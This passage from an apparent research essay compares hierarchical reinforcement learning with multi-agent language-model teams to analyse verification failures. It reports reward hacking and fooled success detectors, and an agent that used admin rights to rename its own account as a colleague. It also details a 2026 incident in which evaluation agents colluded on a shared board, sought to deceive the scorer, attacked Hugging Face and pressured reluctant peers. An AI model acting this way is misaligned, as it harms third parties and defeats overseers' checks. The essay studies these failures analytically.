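That conclusion is also too strong given *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which tested whether a model's check of its own answers distinguishes right ones from wrong ones. On a set of science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored a right answer higher than a wrong one about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure for the smaller version was about 77 percent, and its results were mixed on a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions.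 A model's check of its own work is useful on some tasks, but a team shouldn't count it as an independent opinion.

### Success detectors in reinforcement learning

So far, weak verification might seem to be a new problem that arose when language models replaced formulas. But many robots have no formula for success either. A camera image does not contain a number for how well a towel is folded, so researchers often train a classifier to recognize success. In *SERL* (2024), a toolkit for training robots, the reward for reaching a state s can be

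r(s) = log p(e | s),

where p(e | s) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the robot has succeeded. The worker in a hierarchy could receive its reward in the same way, and the manager could use the same estimate to decide when to move on.

A classifier can be wrong without anyone trying to fool it. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) describes an agent in a U-shaped maze whose classifier gave high values to states near the goal. It also gave fairly high values to states near the start, because their coordinates were similar to the goal's even though a wall separated them from it. The agent went into a corner near the start instead of going around the wall.

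Training makes such errors worse, because maximizing the classifier's output pushes the policy toward states where that output is wrongly high. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), this happens when the policy reaches states unlike those in the classifier's training data, and preventing it in advance would require examples of failure that cover every possible state. *SERL* offers a remedy called VICE, which repeatedly adds the states the robot visits to the classifier's training data as failures. If the classifier wrongly gives one of these states a high score, the next round of training lowers the reward for that state.

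Agents do not always exploit the model that judges them. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents only on the judgements of a model that compares images with text. The true reward rose along with the judged reward, and the researchers saw no exploitation within their training budget, though longer training might have produced some.

General-purpose models that handle both images and text are now replacing purpose-built classifiers for detecting whether a task succeeded. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as answering a question about a video, such as whether the robot had completed its task, in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. Their detector did better than purpose-built ones when the wording or the scene was new, but everyday videos filmed by people remained difficult.

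Newer detectors still make simple mistakes. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to an attempt in which the robot was holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly put it down. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model asked for a yes or no answered yes too often. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 removed many of the false successes. A developer could apply the same threshold to the verifier in an agent team, but the verifier would then reject more good work.

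A false success is usually worse than a false failure. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that rewards for things an agent had not done slowed its learning more than leaving out the rewards altogether. In a hierarchy, a false success is also worse because later steps depend on it. If a detector wrongly reports that a drawer is still closed, the robot wastes some time, but if it wrongly reports that the drawer is open, the robot moves on to steps that need an open drawer.

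*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies a hierarchy in which a planning model gives a robot's controller instructions in words. It compares three rules for deciding when the planner takes over again: a success detector, a fixed time limit, and the planner's own forecast of how long each instruction would take. The detector did consistently well and the forecasts did worst, probably because the controller's speed was hard to predict. When the researchers made the detector less accurate, the system tolerated moderate error, but a high error rate significantly reduced its performance.

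The detector in the main experiments was a language model that could read the simulator's internal state, so it was more accurate than a detector on most real robots would probably be. Hu and colleagues also found that a fixed time limit of four to eight seconds was reasonable. When the time is up, the planner looks at the scene again whether or not the controller has finished, so no component has to report success. An orchestrator could similarly inspect the files at regular intervals instead of waiting for a subagent to report that they are ready.

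### Which failures of checking have counterparts

A false "done" signal is the same failure in HRL when a learned detector decides whether a task has succeeded. In both systems, a model judges success from indirect evidence and accepts a result that only looks right, as with the chess program that compiled and the toy monkey above the towel.

A robot policy learns to fool its classifier because doing so earns reward. A subagent in a prompted team has not been trained against that team's verifier, so its false reports are only partly comparable. They could become fully comparable in a system like M-GRPO, where half of the subagent's reward can come from another model's judgement of its work. Such systems could borrow a remedy from VICE and keep retraining the judge on bad work it has recently accepted.

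A robot can fool a camera-based classifier only by creating a scene that looks like success, but a language-model subagent can change nothing and write that the work is finished, perhaps with a convincing explanation. Developers can test how much a verifier relies on such claims by giving it the same files with different reports and checking whether a confident report changes its verdict.

A verifier's bias toward mistakes like its own also depends on the verifier being a language model, at least in the form that Lu and colleagues measured. A robot's success classifier can recognize success but cannot perform the task, so it has no solutions of its own to favor. A worker and a classifier that shared part of a network might both miss the same object, but a designer can give them separate networks. A developer who replaces a team's verifier with another company's model has less control over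 shared errors, because the two models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

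## Agents that pursue ends nobody assigned

An accurate check on the finished work can still pass a run in which an agent broke rules to produce it or did damage along the way. MAST has the same limitation, because it counts a run as failed when the team does not achieve its task. Its annotators can mark a broken requirement in a successful run, but only if the task stated that requirement, and task descriptions leave many rules unstated. For example, a user who asks an agent to book a flight does not also tell it to leave other people's accounts alone.

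Wang and colleagues define success more fully. They describe a task as

S = (G, I, A, B),

where G is a test of the final outcome, I is a set of conditions that must hold throughout, A is the set of authorized actions, and B is the budget. A run completes the task if it passes G at the end. It completes the task compliantly only if every action also belonged to A and the conditions in I held. A third acceptable ending is safe termination, in which the agent stops or asks for help in a way the task allows. Under G alone, an agent that deletes a colleague's files to make room for its own has succeeded, and one that correctly reports an impossible task has failed.

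In HRL, the designer defines A by choosing which actions the worker has. A language-model agent with a browser can do almost anything its account permits, so part of A is defined only by a description that the agent has to interpret.

### Workers that earn the reward and miss the purpose

The robot at the two doors did what its subtask described, though it served the larger task badly. A worker can also earn the reward without actually doing the subtask, which is called reward hacking. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from reward misspecification, the designer's mistake that makes it possible.

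A famous example comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, with one policy and no manager. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. If a loop of three targets took 20 steps and earned 30 points, and finishing earned 100, the agent would earn 1,500 points by circling for 1,000 steps.

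An HRL worker rewarded for each target would learn to circle in the same way. But a manager rewarded only for finishing would get no reward from the circling, so it could learn to set a different subgoal. A manager also rewarded for targets would lose this safeguard.

The form of the subgoal reward matters too. A worker that gets a point for every metre it moves towards a target, and loses nothing for moving away, can collect reward forever by moving back and forth. HIRO's worker gains nothing by doing this, because its reward at each step is minus the remaining distance. FeUdal Networks offers another safeguard by including the task's return in the worker's objective, R + αRᴵ, where R is the task return and Rᴵ is the subgoal return. If a trick raises the subgoal return by 10 and lowers the task return by 4, it increases the objective only when α is above 0.4.

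Reward hacking also occurs when agents create idle subagents to earn a bonus and when robots learn to fool success detectors. In all these cases, training strengthens whatever behavior raises the measured reward.

### The agent that renamed its own account

Agents sometimes take unauthorized actions that gain them nothing. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 office tasks, in which an agent can message colleagues played by a language model. Wang and colleagues reconstructed one run from its log of 201 events. In that run, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server.

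The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user management page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the code or changed the name back.

Xu and colleagues appear to describe the same case, but in their version the agent could not find the right person and renamed another user. They present this as a fake shortcut that skips the hard part of a task. If both accounts describe the same run, the one based on the full log is probably more accurate.

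The agent seems to have treated a matching name as if it were the person, but the benchmark's goal test did not reward this. The task required copied code and a running server, and the agent produced neither. If a faulty goal test was involved, it was the agent's own judgement that it had asked Alex. Even that does not explain the renaming well, because the message went to someone else.

The benchmark would not necessarily have penalized the renaming either. It scores a run as

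0.5 · (points earned / points available) + 0.5 · (1 if the run passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0).

A run with three of four points scores 0.375. The formula does not penalize unauthorized actions, so an agent that renamed an account and then completed the task would score 1 unless a checkpoint covered the account.

Excessive permissions clearly played a part, because the agent presumably could not have opened the administration page with an ordinary employee's account. But an ordinary account would not have stopped the agent from writing to the wrong person or from waiting until the run ended.

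A misread task is the least convincing explanation, because the instruction named the colleague and the information needed, and the agent addressed its question to Alex. Wang and colleagues trace the fault to the agent's decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory. I think this is right, and that the agent's permissions allowed it to carry out a bad idea in a shared system. To test this, one could rerun the task from just before the decision with an ordinary account. If the agent then searched the directory, removing the permission would have been enough to prevent the failure. If it invented another shortcut, the main problem would be how it responds to being stuck.

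The case has at most a partial counterpart in HRL. A worker with too many available actions can also do damage, but it does so while exploring or because the harmful action has earned reward. This agent stood to gain no reward from the new name, which mattered only because people use names to identify each other.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used a shared software service as a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent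 organization that evaluates AI models, had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

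The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. However, they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks for a task that was impossible to do as intended.

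This behaviour could fall under MAST's "disobey task specification" label, because the instructions said to use only the specified flaw. ChatDev's Wordle program received the same label for using a fixed list of words.

### What the agents were after

METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. One agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
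|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Labelling agents judged that about 60 percent of the agents were mainly motivated to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent to find solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the messages and the projects the agents organized also show an interest in the scorer.

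Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would give the others information, so a wish to pass their own tests does not explain everything they did. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and put pressure on those who hesitated. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But one with a very large remaining budget also agreed to end its run early.

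The agents also formed their own hierarchy. One agent began assigning work to others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it. It was in effect an orchestrator, although no developer had given it that role or any subagents.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management research, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. They warn that when this zone is wide, harmful requests can spread quickly along a chain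 of agents. In this attack, the zone included instructions from agents that had no authority to give them.

A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset. But METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### How much HRL could have predicted

HRL researchers could have predicted that agents would pursue the measured score. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. This fully matches a worker exploiting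 its subgoal reward, since in both cases training rewarded a result regardless of how the system achieved it.

A worker learns from rewards it has received, so it can't respond to a rule that its reward does not contain. During the evaluation, however, the ExploitGym agents spent days trying to satisfy a check they had only read about. Training probably made them inclined to look for ways around a scorer, but they needed language to form a false belief about this scorer.

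The agents' persistence more closely resembles that of options with no termination condition for failure. OpenAI says one cause is that the models had no safe way to exit impossible tasks. It plans to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping, which resembles Dietterich's practice of specifying bad endings as well as good ones.

Nobody could have predicted the message board from HRL, because HRL workers act one at a time. An option can change the world for the next one, for example by leaving a door open, but it has no separate task that it could ask another option to help with. A worker also receives subgoals only through an input that its manager controls, so another worker cannot give it a new one.

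Reinforcement learning in general may still be partly responsible for such behavior. OpenAI trains some models to delegate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that the habit of communicating spread to tasks without the tool. During training, agents sometimes left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid, and other agents found them and realized that they were not alone. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the use of such improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A researcher who had noticed the first notes could therefore have predicted that rewarded ones would become more common, but the structure of HRL gives no reason to look for such notes.

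Some remedies also depend on language. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. The prompt and software changed together, so the result does not show how much the system prompt alone contributed.

### Catalogues that include such failures

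Two catalogues from 2025 cover failures that do not show up as an unfinished task. Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems separates safety failures from security failures, and new failures from existing ones. The new failures, such as one agent impersonating another, are specific to agents. The existing ones had already appeared in other AI systems but matter more when a model can act. They include incorrect permissions and excessive agency, and the renamed account fits either category.

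Microsoft classifies failures as new or existing by comparing agents with earlier generative AI products, so its division does not show which failures are new relative to HRL. For example, Microsoft counts misinterpreted instructions as an existing failure, although a HIRO worker cannot misinterpret its subgoal.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents should cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not. The message board was mainly a case of collusion, and closer cooperation among the agents made the result worse for everyone else. The agents also miscoordinated when they overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. The renamed account does not clearly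 fit any of these categories, because only one agent was at fault.

Something like collusion can arise in HRL without any messages. When every missed subgoal brings a penalty, a manager probably learns to set subgoals that are very close. This suits both levels but worsens performance on the task. Each level is only following its own reward, though, and a designer could end the arrangement by changing the penalty. The agents on the message board had no common reward that a designer could change, and they recruited each other in writing.
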